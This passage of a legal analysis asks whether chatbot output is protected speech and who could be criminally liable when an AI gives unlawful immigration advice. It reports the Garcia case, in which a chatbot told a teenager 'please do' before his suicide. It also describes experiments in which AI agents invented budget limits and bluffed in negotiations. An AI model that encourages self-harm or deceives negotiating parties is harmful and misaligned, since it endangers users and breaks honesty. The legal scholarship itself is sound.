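A chatbot usually answers one user at a time and fits its reply to what that user has typed, so the exchange can resemble Freeman's work for Prather more than his seminars. A user can paste in a draft tax return, ask whether it will get him out of paying tax, and revise it after each reply. He can also disclose his plans, as the informant did to Arthur. The conversation may then contain everything a human adviser would need to know to be guilty under the statute in that case, even if no one at the company has read it.

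Like Paladin, however, the developer also serves many people it has never met. It can be nearly certain that some users will misuse the answers, even if it doesn't know which users. A rule based on audience size would give no clear result, because a court could count either the single user in the conversation or everyone who uses the product.

A general-purpose chatbot has no medical or legal licence. A licence lets a regulator discipline an adviser for bad advice without a criminal trial, and gives the listener some reason to trust the adviser. Kozinski wrote in *Conant* that chat rooms could not replace individual advice from a doctor with years of training. But the lack of a licence would not by itself remove First Amendment protection. Freeman was not a lawyer, and Kennedy still held that the jury should have considered his free-speech defence.

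The user also lacks the relationship that a patient has with a doctor or a client has with a lawyer. The order in *Conant* protected sincere medical judgements, and the Ninth Circuit read it as covering recommendations made within a genuine doctor-patient relationship. A company would struggle to describe an automated reply in those terms. Rule 1.2(d) is likewise written for a lawyer who knows her client's plans, can judge whether they are criminal and can refuse to help.

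The greatest difference with a chatbot is that no person writes its answer. Freeman chose what to tell Prather, and Paladin decided to sell a finished book whose words a jury could read as evidence of its intent. A chatbot generates its reply after the user asks, and usually nobody at the company sees it before the user does. If the reply urged a user to commit a crime, its wording would be much weaker evidence of what anyone at the company intended than the manual was of Paladin's intent.

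## Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

Because no person writes a chatbot's answer, the First Amendment may not cover it. A court has to decide this before it reaches the exception in *Hansen*, because a state needs the exception only if the First Amendment covers the answer. A legislature can ban a dangerous toaster without proving that the manufacturer wanted a fire, and it can regulate a chatbot's advice in the same way if the First Amendment doesn't cover that advice.

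### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on this question came from a civil lawsuit over a boy's death. In April 2023, fourteen-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he was addicted to it within a couple of months. He talked mostly to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. In February 2024 he asked that chatbot what it would say if he could "come home right now". It replied "please do", and he took his own life moments later.

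Garcia sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had provided computing services. She alleged that the app was a defective product, that the defendants were negligent and failed to warn users, and that they deceived users with chatbots that claimed to be real people. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, arguing that the First Amendment barred every claim. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

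On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, although litigants normally cannot assert the rights of others. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women. The seller could defend its customers' rights because the law restricted what it could sell them.

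The company still had to show that the chatbot's words were speech. It compared them to the dialogue of video-game characters and to conversations on social media, both of which courts had protected. Conway answered that the company had to explain *how* the chatbot's words were like these, and that it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots.) She was therefore "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

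Conway did not rule that the output was unprotected, though some headlines suggested she had, such as the law firm Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She qualified her ruling with the words "at this stage". A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggested that defence lawyers would read them as an invitation to try again later in the case.

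Conway also allowed the product claims to proceed, but only if they arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas expressed in it. Failing to check users' ages is such a defect. A complaint that a chatbot encouraged a crime seems closer to an objection to the ideas expressed. But Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", and a plaintiff could say the same about almost any harmful answer.

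The order also let Garcia pursue a civil claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help, and recklessness would not have been enough. But she did not have to allege that Google wanted anyone to be harmed, whereas *Hansen* requires a person accused of facilitation to intend the unlawful act.

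Conway let most of the claims proceed but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case. Several free-speech groups urged Conway to permit an immediate appeal, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

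The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025) warned in a brief that the first ruling on a new technology can set the law for decades. It cited *Hansen* on the danger that uncertain laws will silence speakers. The parties settled in January 2026 without an appeals court ruling. In late February, Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* still described the settlement as pending, and lawyers were disputing their fees.

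### Barrett's questions about AI in *Moody v. NetChoice*

Conway relied on a concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) by Justice Barrett, who had also written *Hansen*. *Moody* concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. A majority of the Supreme Court considered moderation expressive when a company applies its own content rules. Barrett agreed, and her concurrence discussed automation.

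She reasoned that if a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular position, the algorithm carries out a choice made by people. She was less sure that any human being has made an expressive choice when a company's owners "hand the reins" to an AI tool, tell it to remove "hateful" posts, and let a language model decide what is hateful. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, she wrote that technology "may attenuate the connection" between moderation and people's right to decide which ideas deserve expression. The Volokh Conspiracy noted in 2025 that Justices Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch also asked whether decisions by AI are as expressive as human ones.

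These remarks only weakly support Conway's ruling. Barrett asked questions without answering them, and another post on The Volokh Conspiracy criticised her for discussing "issues that are not present here". Her example also concerned the removal of posts, which conveys a message only if somebody meant it to. But a reader can understand the sentences in a chatbot's answer regardless of who or what produced them. Lyons (2026) similarly argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that if burning a flag can be speech because it communicates something, it would be strange to exclude actual words.

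The remarks are better evidence of how four justices might approach a future case. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), takes the remarks as a sign that expression may deserve less protection when humans have little input.

### Other cases

Courts have not treated automated output consistently. The law firm Davis+Gilbert, in *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*, contrasted *Garcia* with a Georgia state court ruling that suggested chatbot output could be expressive speech.

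Libel cases may also imply that the First Amendment covers AI output. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over statements that its AI tools generated about him. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes Starbuck's theory for proving "actual malice", which means that a speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice is a First Amendment standard, so a court that applied it to AI output would be treating the output as speech. The standard does not require a purpose to cause harm, so First Amendment coverage would not by itself entitle AI companies to the protection of the intent requirement in *Hansen*.

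In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law on personalised social media feeds for minors. According to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026), the judge regarded such feeds as a "mirror" of users' interests and not as free speech. Techdirt complains, in the rest of the title of *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), that the ruling leaves recommendations unprotected. A chatbot's reply also depends on its user, but the mirror comparison fits it less well because the reply usually contains information the user did not have.

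Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged a Minnesota law against software that makes fake nude images, Masnick and Gellis reported in *strict scrutiny* in July. According to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), Musk's side lost a ruling in September because it had waited almost three months to sue, a reason that does not depend on whether AI images are speech. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also raised the First Amendment in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, and the widow who is suing it disputes that defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech therefore remained contested in late 2026, and the arguments of scholars and advocacy groups matter more than they would if higher courts had settled the question.

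### The developer's expressive choices

One argument for protection is that a chatbot's output carries its developer's expression. A developer selects the training data, sets goals for the model's behaviour and decides what it should refuse to discuss. In *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) compares these decisions to those of a newspaper editor or parade organiser, who express themselves by choosing what to include. By September Barthold worked for NetChoice, the industry group in the *Moody* case. At a congressional briefing transcribed by NetCaucus (2026), he gave further examples of developers' decisions, such as whether a chatbot has a sense of humour and how firmly it disagrees with a user who is wrong.

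FIRE makes a similar argument and adds that users contribute their own expression through their prompts. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Peter Salib reports that Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson suggested in a 2023 essay that in many common cases the output will be its creators' speech, a view he opposes.

Salib replies that developers do not build a general-purpose chatbot to express anything in particular. They want it to discuss almost any subject, so most of its answers concern matters they have never considered, and some contain opinions they would reject. A chatbot asked for its favourite number could name any of infinitely many numbers, and its developer would disagree with nearly all of those answers. The developer also cannot reliably predict an answer, because the model learns its own rules in training and they are too complex for people to interpret. Salib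 compares the developer to a parent, who influences how a child talks but does not author what the child says.

Salib's objection is convincing for individual answers but weaker for a developer's general policies. Developers cannot predict each sentence a chatbot writes, but they can make it more or less agreeable. At the same briefing, Megan Iorio of EPIC said that some of what developers do is expressive and much of it is not, which seems right. A law that ordered chatbots to praise the governor would override a choice developers had made about political subjects. A lawsuit over a dangerous answer that the developer had tried to prevent would not interfere with the developer's expression in the same way.

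If the output is the developer's speech, a state that punishes unlawful advice must show that the advice falls within an exception to First Amendment protection or satisfy ordinary First Amendment scrutiny. *Hansen* would help the state most when the developer intended a particular unlawful act, which will be rare. A developer that claims the output as its own speech also takes a risk, because a prosecutor could use the claim to argue that the developer gave the advice. The claim still would not prove that the developer intended a crime, since an editor can be responsible for an article without wanting readers to commit one.

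### The user's right to receive information

A court does not need to find a human author if the right belongs to the reader. At the briefing, Barthold pointed out that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, although he died in Greece more than two thousand years ago and has no First Amendment rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court relied on the recipient's rights when it struck down a law that required people to return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

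Lyons gives the examples of a patient who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis and a tenant who asks about her legal rights. If the government blocks the answer, the person who asked loses most. Political control is another concern. Someone interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* warned that, without speech protection, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders.

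This argument is stronger than the one based on developers' choices because it does not depend on how much anyone controlled a particular sentence. It also has some support in *Garcia*, where Conway let the company raise its users' rights. She then asked whether the output was expressive, and her answer depended partly on human choices. But if readers have an independent right to information, it is unclear why the source must have made an expressive choice.

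The precedents don't settle how strong the right is. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had kept out of the country. The Court recognised their interest in hearing him but let the exclusion stand. Barthold calls the case "a wash" for his argument. He also concedes that *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protected a man who kept obscene films at home, rests partly on privacy.

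*Hansen* is hard to apply to the listener-rights argument because Barrett's exception depends on the intent of the person giving the advice, and the argument applies even when no person gave it. A state might look at the user's purpose instead. Someone who asks how to disable an alarm for a burglary has a weaker claim to the answer than a novelist who asks the same question. But the company would have to distinguish between the two users, and a strict law might lead it to refuse both.

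In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance under which a bookseller had been convicted of possessing an obscene book. The ordinance did not require him to know what was in the book, and the Court reasoned that booksellers would protect themselves by stocking fewer books, including fewer lawful ones. If the same reasoning applies to chatbots, a state could not hold a company criminally liable for every unlawful answer regardless of what the company knew. But the ordinance failed because it had no knowledge requirement, so *Smith* does not establish that the state must prove purpose.

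### Salib's case for weaker protection

Salib reaches his conclusion by ruling out each possible speaker. The AI system has no constitutional rights, a point Conway also made in a footnote. The developer does not communicate its own thoughts through the answers, and the user asked the question to get something other than her own thoughts. A corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people who make it up, so if none of them is speaking, the company that owns the system cannot claim the output as protected speech either.

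FIRE objects that governments can control expression by regulating any part of the process that produces it, for example by licensing printers instead of silencing authors. Salib partly agrees. He thinks the First Amendment still applies, but less strictly, when a law limits what people can hear or the tools they use to speak. If a court treats the output as something people listen to, he would uphold a law that serves a "legitimate" and "bona fide" government interest. If people use the system as a tool for composing their own speech, he would apply intermediate scrutiny, which is more demanding.

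Salib and the defenders of listener rights therefore agree that a law on chatbot output can affect users' rights, but they disagree about how much justification the government needs. Salib's lenient test is worded like the one in *Mandel*, but that case concerned which foreigners to admit, a subject on which courts usually defer to the government. A law on what Americans may read at home looks more like the postcard rule in *Lamont*, which the Court struck down. Salib argues persuasively that an answer need not be anyone's speech, but less persuasively that the reader's interest in it deserves so little protection.

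Salib wants lawmakers to be able to stop AI systems from helping people make chemical weapons or attack computer networks, and he fears that courts would strike down effective rules if they treated the output as fully protected. On his view, a state could ban such help without relying on *Hansen*'s exception, and so without proving that anyone at the company wanted an attack, provided the law met the weaker test. If a court went further than Salib and held that the First Amendment did not apply at all, the law would not have to meet even that test.

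### Purpose as a requirement of the statute

A ruling that chatbot output is not speech would not change what an existing criminal statute requires. The purpose requirement in clause (iv) comes from its verbs, which apply to conduct as well as speech, so a prosecutor who charged a chatbot company under the clause would still have to prove purpose.

The ruling could matter more for a new statute. Suppose a state made it a crime to supply an AI system that "encourages" users to break the law, and did not mention intent. A company charged under the statute could argue, as the government did in *Hansen*, that the court should read the verb narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem, but only if the output is protected speech. Without that argument, the company could still point to the criminal-law meaning of "encourages" and to the general presumption that a crime requires a guilty state of mind.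 But that presumption often requires only knowledge of the relevant facts, which is easier to prove than purpose.

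## Whose purpose counts when an AI system gives the advice

The government could convict someone under clause (iv) over a chatbot's advice only if that person wanted a particular unlawful stay. Hansen gave the advice himself and profited from it, so his jury had only one person's intentions to consider. A chatbot's advice involves a user who asks for it, an AI system that writes it, a developer that built the underlying model, and sometimes an operator that put the chatbot on its website. If one party wants the unlawful stay and another supplies the encouragement, the government may be unable to convict anyone.

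### The AI system

Prosecutors cannot charge the AI system that writes the advice, because clause (iv) applies to a "person". Immigration law defines that term as "an individual or an organization", and a language model is neither.

Congress could change that, since the law already treats some nonhuman things as persons. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes an abstract by Shruti Rajagopalan that gives corporations, Hindu idols and rivers as examples. Each of these has human officeholders who act for it and can be questioned, prosecuted or replaced. An AI agent may have no identifiable human in that role. Punishment would also be difficult. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that if a court disabled an agent that had committed a crime, someone could start a new copy under a new identity, and it could commit the same crime again.

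Writers disagree about whether an AI system can have a purpose. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current systems do not have intentions in the way humans do. They worry that laws based on intent might therefore give companies immunity for whatever their AI programs do, and they propose two substitutes. The law could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human defendant would have to act with purpose, knowledge or recklessness to be liable, the test could instead be whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program took reasonable care.

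Ayres and Balkin argue that the usual reason for examining a speaker's state of mind does not apply to AI. The Supreme Court requires proof of a guilty mind in some speech cases, such as prosecutions for threats, so that fear of punishment does not silence lawful speakers. A program does not fear punishment, but the company that runs it does, and it may respond by withholding lawful material, like the booksellers in *Smith v. California*.

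Their detailed examples are defamation and copyright infringement, which people mostly pursue in civil lawsuits. In a prosecution under clause (iv), their proposal would replace purpose with something close to negligence. After *Hansen*, only Congress, not a judge, could make that change.

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) make the best case for the opposite view. They argue that legal intent has never been simply a description of a mental state, since courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. A system's lack of consciousness therefore does not settle whether the law should treat its conduct as intentional.

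They support this with two experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a working web server despite missing software, permission errors and corrupted files, all introduced by the researchers. Over fifty trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal, and it almost always tried a new method instead of repeating a failed command. In the other, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. A jury that saw a human employee persist or bluff like this could reasonably infer that the employee had a purpose.

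Some philosophers would go further. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) discusses interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. The theory is controversial and hard to apply to chatbots. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a formal definition of intention and tests it on AI systems, but acknowledges that it is unclear how far its assumptions hold for language models.

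The experiments are also weaker evidence about a visa question than they seem. The researchers gave the agents their goals, such as building the server or minimising cost. A general-purpose chatbot normally has no instructions about which country a user should live in. Its behaviour might show that it aims to answer her question or please her, but her overstay would only be a consequence of the answer. If somebody had told the chatbot to keep her in the country, its persistence would serve that person's goal, and a prosecutor could charge that person.

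Gervais and Nay oppose convicting AI systems. They write that criminal punishment presupposes an entity that people can blame and sanction in a morally meaningful way, and that AI systems do not qualify. Like Ayres and Balkin, they would hold the people and companies who deploy the systems responsible. Neither view would let a prosecutor charge an AI system, even if it can have a purpose.

### The user

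The user is usually the one with a criminal aim. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that if someone asks a chatbot how to commit a burglary and then commits it, the chatbot's help does not change the analysis of his guilt. *Unsettled Law* (2024) warns that users could be guilty of crimes while developers are in effect immune, because a developer does not know what the model will write in response to a given prompt.

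Clause (iv) does not fit this pattern when the user is the noncitizen. She may want to stay, but the clause punishes people who encourage a noncitizen, and she is the one being encouraged. Her own overstay would generally be only a civil violation, and if the advice was wrong, she may be the person it harmed most.

A user can violate clause (iv) by passing on an AI system's advice. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a message that will persuade his cousin to stay past her departure date, and then sends it to her. He is as guilty as if he had written the message himself, because he wants a particular unlawful stay and has encouraged it.

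The user's purpose does not make the chatbot company guilty too, because the company may have helped him without sharing that purpose. If he told the chatbot that the message was for a character in a novel, the company could not have learned his real purpose even by reading the conversation.

### The operator

Operators are more likely than developers to have a criminal purpose, because an operator chooses what its chatbot is for, usually in written instructions that the user does not see. An operator that tells its chatbot to talk visitors into overstaying has chosen the unlawful act and is using the chatbot to encourage it. Criminal law has long held people responsible for offences they commit through an innocent intermediary, so the chatbot's lack of a guilty mind would be no defence.

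Most operators are ordinary businesses, and a prosecutor would have to show that a particular operator did more than tolerate misuse. Just Security compares two federal prosecutions that depended on this distinction. One involved Backpage, a website that prosecutors called the internet's leading forum for prostitution advertisements. According to the indictment, its staff edited explicit offers of sex for money out of advertisements before publishing the ads, and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two executives pleaded guilty, and a jury later convicted three others on at least some of the charges.

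The government also charged FedEx with conspiring to distribute drugs, because it delivered for online pharmacies that sold controlled substances without valid prescriptions. Prosecutors alleged that federal agencies had warned FedEx several times and that it kept shipping even after some pharmacy owners had been convicted. But FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as everyone else, and they were a small part of its business. The government dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge had expressed doubts about proof of intent.

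An operator whose chatbot occasionally gives illegal advice is more like FedEx than Backpage. It would be more like Backpage if its staff rewrote the chatbot's instructions to help users hide an overstay from the authorities, or if it depended on customers who wanted such help. The comparison is imperfect because the government never explained why it dropped the FedEx case, and a dismissal by prosecutors sets no precedent.

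The Justice Department has taken a similar position on new technology. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, said in a speech on digital assets that developers of "neutral tools" who have no criminal intent should generally not be responsible for other people's misuse of those tools. His remarks are reassuring for AI companies, but a later administration could abandon the policy they describe.

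### How a company has a state of mind

Operators and developers are usually companies, and a company can want or know something only through people. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), prosecutors charged a railway and its assistant traffic manager with giving illegal rebates to favoured shippers. The Supreme Court set the basic federal rule that a company can be guilty of an employee's crime if the employee commits it within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If a manager at a chatbot company wrote chatbot instructions meant to get customers to overstay their visas, the company could be guilty of the manager's crime.

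Usually no employee chooses what a chatbot tells a user. Just Security suggests that courts might one day treat an AI agent as they treat an employee, and cites a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada liable in 2024 for its chatbot's wrong information about fares. But the airline was liable for negligent misrepresentation, which does not require a guilty purpose. The 1909 rule attributes an employee's intent to the company, but it does not solve the problem when the "employee" is a chatbot, because a court must first decide that the chatbot had an intent to attribute.

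Courts sometimes treat a company as knowing everything its employees collectively know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), which Gervais and Nay cite, a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by using several cheques at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals as federal law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them. An appeals court approved this instruction, partly because a bank could otherwise avoid liability by dividing up the work.

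*Operational Agency* (2026) maintains that employees' purposes can be added together in the same way, but that is doubtful. One clerk may know the amount of a cheque and another may know who cashed it, and together they know that the bank should file a report. But if neither clerk wants the law broken, combining their knowledge does not create a purpose to break it. Courts have been cautious even about pooling knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case, a federal appeals court set aside a verdict because the jury might have found guilty knowledge by piecing together what several innocent employees knew.

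*Wilful blindness* can also substitute for knowledge. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, quotes the test from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Recklessness is not enough. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

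Both doctrines are hard to apply to chatbot records. A user's plan may be in a conversation stored on the company's computers, but pooled knowledge consists of what employees know, and perhaps no employee has read the conversation. That changes if an automatic alert brings the conversation to an employee's attention. Wilful blindness might apply if a manager who expected such alerts switched them off to avoid learning what a particular customer was doing. A company that leaves conversations unread to protect its users' privacy has a better explanation, but a jury would not have to believe it.

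A prosecutor who proved all of this would have shown only that the company knew about the plan. Under *Hansen*, the prosecutor must also prove that the company wanted the plan carried out.

### Suppliers who know about misuse

Sellers of ordinary goods, like chatbot developers, often know that some customers will break the law with their help. In *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911), a copyright case that Ochoa describes, the Supreme Court noted that a liquor seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's unlawful plan had not been enough to connect the seller with the plan.

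*People v. Lauria* (1967) gives the fullest account of when a supplier's knowledge can be evidence of intent. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service in Los Angeles. He admitted that some of his customers were prostitutes and said he tolerated them as long as they paid their bills. The state charged him with conspiring with three of them to commit prostitution. A California appeals court agreed with the trial judge that the case should not proceed, because the evidence showed that Lauria knew about the crimes but not that he intended to further them.

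The court listed circumstances in which a jury could infer intent from knowledge. A supplier may charge criminals inflated prices, which gives him a stake in their success. His product may have no legitimate use, or he may sell a customer far more than any lawful business could need. None of these applied to Lauria. The court added that knowledge alone might be enough for serious crimes, citing the example of an answering service that keeps taking calls for a customer it knows is extorting a ransom.

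The U.S. Supreme Court had found such circumstances in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). A mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 morphine tablets a month, when an average doctor needed no more than 400 weaker ones a year. It offered him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the pharmacy that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. The Court held that the pharmacy could be guilty of conspiracy because it had joined the doctor's scheme.

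Three recent decisions apply similar reasoning to large companies, though all three came in civil suits. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies under an antiterrorism statute. The companies knew that supporters of the militant group ISIS used their platforms, and the relatives argued that the companies' algorithms had promoted ISIS content. To be liable under the statute, the companies had to have knowingly given substantial help. The Court ruled for the companies because they had treated ISIS like their billion-plus other users and were not closely enough connected to the attack.

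*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) is closer to criminal law. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits of this kind, so Mexico had to allege that the manufacturers aided and abetted illegal sales. Justice Kagan therefore applied the federal law of criminal complicity, including Learned Hand's requirement that a helper wish to bring the crime about. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces passages in which she accepted that the manufacturers knew some dealers sold guns to traffickers. But Mexico had not identified the dealers or any particular illegal sale, and a merchant does not become an accomplice just because he knows some customers will misuse his goods.

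In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music* (March 2026), the Court threw out a $1 billion verdict against an internet provider whose subscribers had shared music illegally. Justice Thomas held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can show this intent by proving that the provider actively encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Mann reports in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider* that Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but would have left open liability for aiding and abetting.

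| Case | Type of case | What the supplier had to know or intend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Direct Sales* | Criminal, federal conspiracy | Intent to further the illegal sales | Evidence sufficient |
| *Lauria* | Criminal, California conspiracy | Intent to further the prostitution | Charges dismissed |
| *Taamneh* | Civil, antiterrorism statute | Knowing and substantial help | Claim failed |
| *Smith & Wesson* | Civil, applying criminal complicity law | Wish to bring about the illegal sales | Claim failed |
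| *Cox* | Civil, copyright | Intent that the service be used to infringe | Provider not liable |

The civil cases help AI companies more than they would help a prosecutor. Mexico and the families in *Taamneh* lost before trial, when they needed only plausible allegations. A prosecutor with similar facts would have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. Conduct sufficient for civil liability would not necessarily be criminal. *Cox* interprets copyright law and does not bind a court applying clause (iv), although Mann expects lawyers to cite it in disputes over AI systems that were not designed to misbehave.

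One way to distinguish purpose from knowledge is to ask whether someone would have failed if the illegal act had never happened. A man who tells his cousin to stay in the country has failed if she leaves. But Cox could still have sold internet access if no subscriber had copied a song illegally, and a chatbot's developer would have lost nothing it was trying to achieve if nobody ever overstayed a visa on the chatbot's advice.

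Some writers would accept less than purpose. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), an article on European law, reports Ashton's proposal to base developers' criminal liability on "oblique or indirect intent". Lawyers generally use this term when someone foresees a result as virtually certain without aiming at it, which American law would usually call knowledge. Even that standard would be difficult to meet under clause (iv), because a developer may be sure that some user will overstay but does not foresee the particular stay that *Hansen* requires a defendant to intend.

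A chatbot differs from the products in these cases because it composes the advice itself, while an answering service passes on messages and an internet provider carries data. Kagan noted in summarising *Taamneh* that nobody had accused the companies of having "encourag[ed], solicit[ed], or advis[ed]" ISIS. A prosecutor could fairly argue that a chatbot company is not a passive bystander when its product advises a user to break the law. That argument would help to prove the act of encouragement, but the prosecutor would still need to prove that someone at the company wanted the user to follow the advice.

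### What could prove a developer's purpose

Advertising is probably the best evidence of a developer's purpose, because people at the company choose its words. The Kalem Company sold film of scenes from *Ben Hur* without permission from the novel's publisher, and it advertised the film for public shows that infringed the copyright. The Supreme Court held it liable because it had "invoked by advertisement" that use. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court confirmed that a distributor can be liable if there is evidence of an unlawful purpose, even if its product also has lawful uses. Prosecutors would have similar evidence against a developer that advertised its chatbot as a way to overstay a visa undetected, or one that tried to attract criminals, as the publisher of the murder manual admitted doing.

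A product's design may also show what its makers wanted. *Operational Agency* gives the example of training that rewards an AI system for getting around copyright protections, which would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. Training a model only to produce forged visa documents would be comparable. Under *Cox*, a design tailored to infringement is enough to establish intent in copyright law, but in a criminal trial the jury would weigh such a design as evidence.

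A general-purpose chatbot is nearly the opposite of such a product, since it also helps with homework and recipes. Weak safeguards add little evidence of criminal purpose. Mexico complained that the gun manufacturers had not made serial numbers harder to remove, and Kagan answered that this omission did not show that the manufacturers had joined in the crimes. A developer that fails to add a filter for advice on illegal immigration is in a similar position. Removing a working filter to attract customers who wanted that advice would be much stronger evidence, because the developer would be deliberately seeking a criminal market.

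Continued help to a known offender is harder to assess. Kagan thought it "far from clear" that selling to known rogue dealers could ever be aiding and abetting on its own. The pharmacy in *Direct Sales* did much more than continue to sell. If a developer learned that one account was producing advice to overstay and left it open, a court would probably treat this only as knowledge. The case for purpose would be stronger if the developer gave the account holder a discount for heavy use or showed him how to avoid its monitoring. It would also be stronger for a more serious crime, if other courts accepted the suggestion in *Lauria* that knowledge might then be enough. The Supreme Court left a related question open in *Rosemond*, using the example of an indifferent gun-shop owner.

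### The "mens rea problem"

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023), published soon after *Hansen*, examines how these rules apply to chatbots. Its example is a user who asks for a manual on becoming a hitman, follows it and kills someone. A human author of such a manual might be liable, as *Rice* shows. But the paper concludes that *Rice* and *Taamneh* together would probably rule out liability for AI companies in all but the most extreme cases. General knowledge that a model gives dangerous advice would probably not be enough, and the paper calls the required state of mind "nearly impossible" to prove against a developer at the scale of modern systems.

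Some scholars call the difficulty of establishing intent behind an AI system's advice the "mens rea problem". In their view, the software has no state of mind, and the company may know only that its product sometimes gives harmful answers. Courts must decide whether that general awareness is enough or whether the company must know about a particular answer. In comparable copyright cases, courts have required knowledge of specific infringements. A user who repeats a chatbot's false statement may believe it, so these scholars accept that nobody may be liable for some harmful speech.

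They think liability is most likely to come from how companies train their models. Suppose a company tells its employees to reward helpful answers, with no exception for criminal requests. An employee who complies may knowingly make the model better at assisting crime. They expect such cases to be rare. Under *Hansen*, the case for liability is even weaker than they suggest, because the employee may only want to do the job as instructed and has no particular crime in mind.

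Henderson and colleagues also discussed an immigrant who overstays a visa because ChatGPT gave bad advice. They wrote that ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, would probably not be liable under *Hansen* "unless it purposefully sought to give false information to immigrants". The conclusion is right, but the condition is not quite what the Court required, because clause (iv) does not depend on false information. A company could be guilty even if its advice was accurate, if it gave the advice because it wanted a particular user to overstay. If it spread lies about visas to embarrass the government, it might not care whether anyone stayed, and so might lack the required purpose.

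They also identified an incentive for companies not to study their chatbots' harmful answers. Studying those answers and training the model to avoid them makes it safer, but also creates records showing that the company knew about the danger. This is a concern where knowledge is enough for liability. It matters less under a purpose requirement, because attempts to stop an answer suggest that the company did not want anyone to act on it. In *Cox*, the provider's repeated efforts to discourage infringement counted in its favour.

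### One visa question and four answers

Suppose a woman whose visa expires on Friday asks a chatbot whether to stay. In answers (a) to (c), the operator is a travel agency that added the chatbot to its website to sell holidays. In answer (d), the operator is a fraudster who sells a worthless route to citizenship, as Hansen did, and has instructed the chatbot to keep clients paying. The table gives the likely result for each party under current criminal law.

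| | (a) States the law and the enforcement risk | (b) Recommends staying | (c) Drafts a false statement | (d) Fraudster's chatbot tells her to stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
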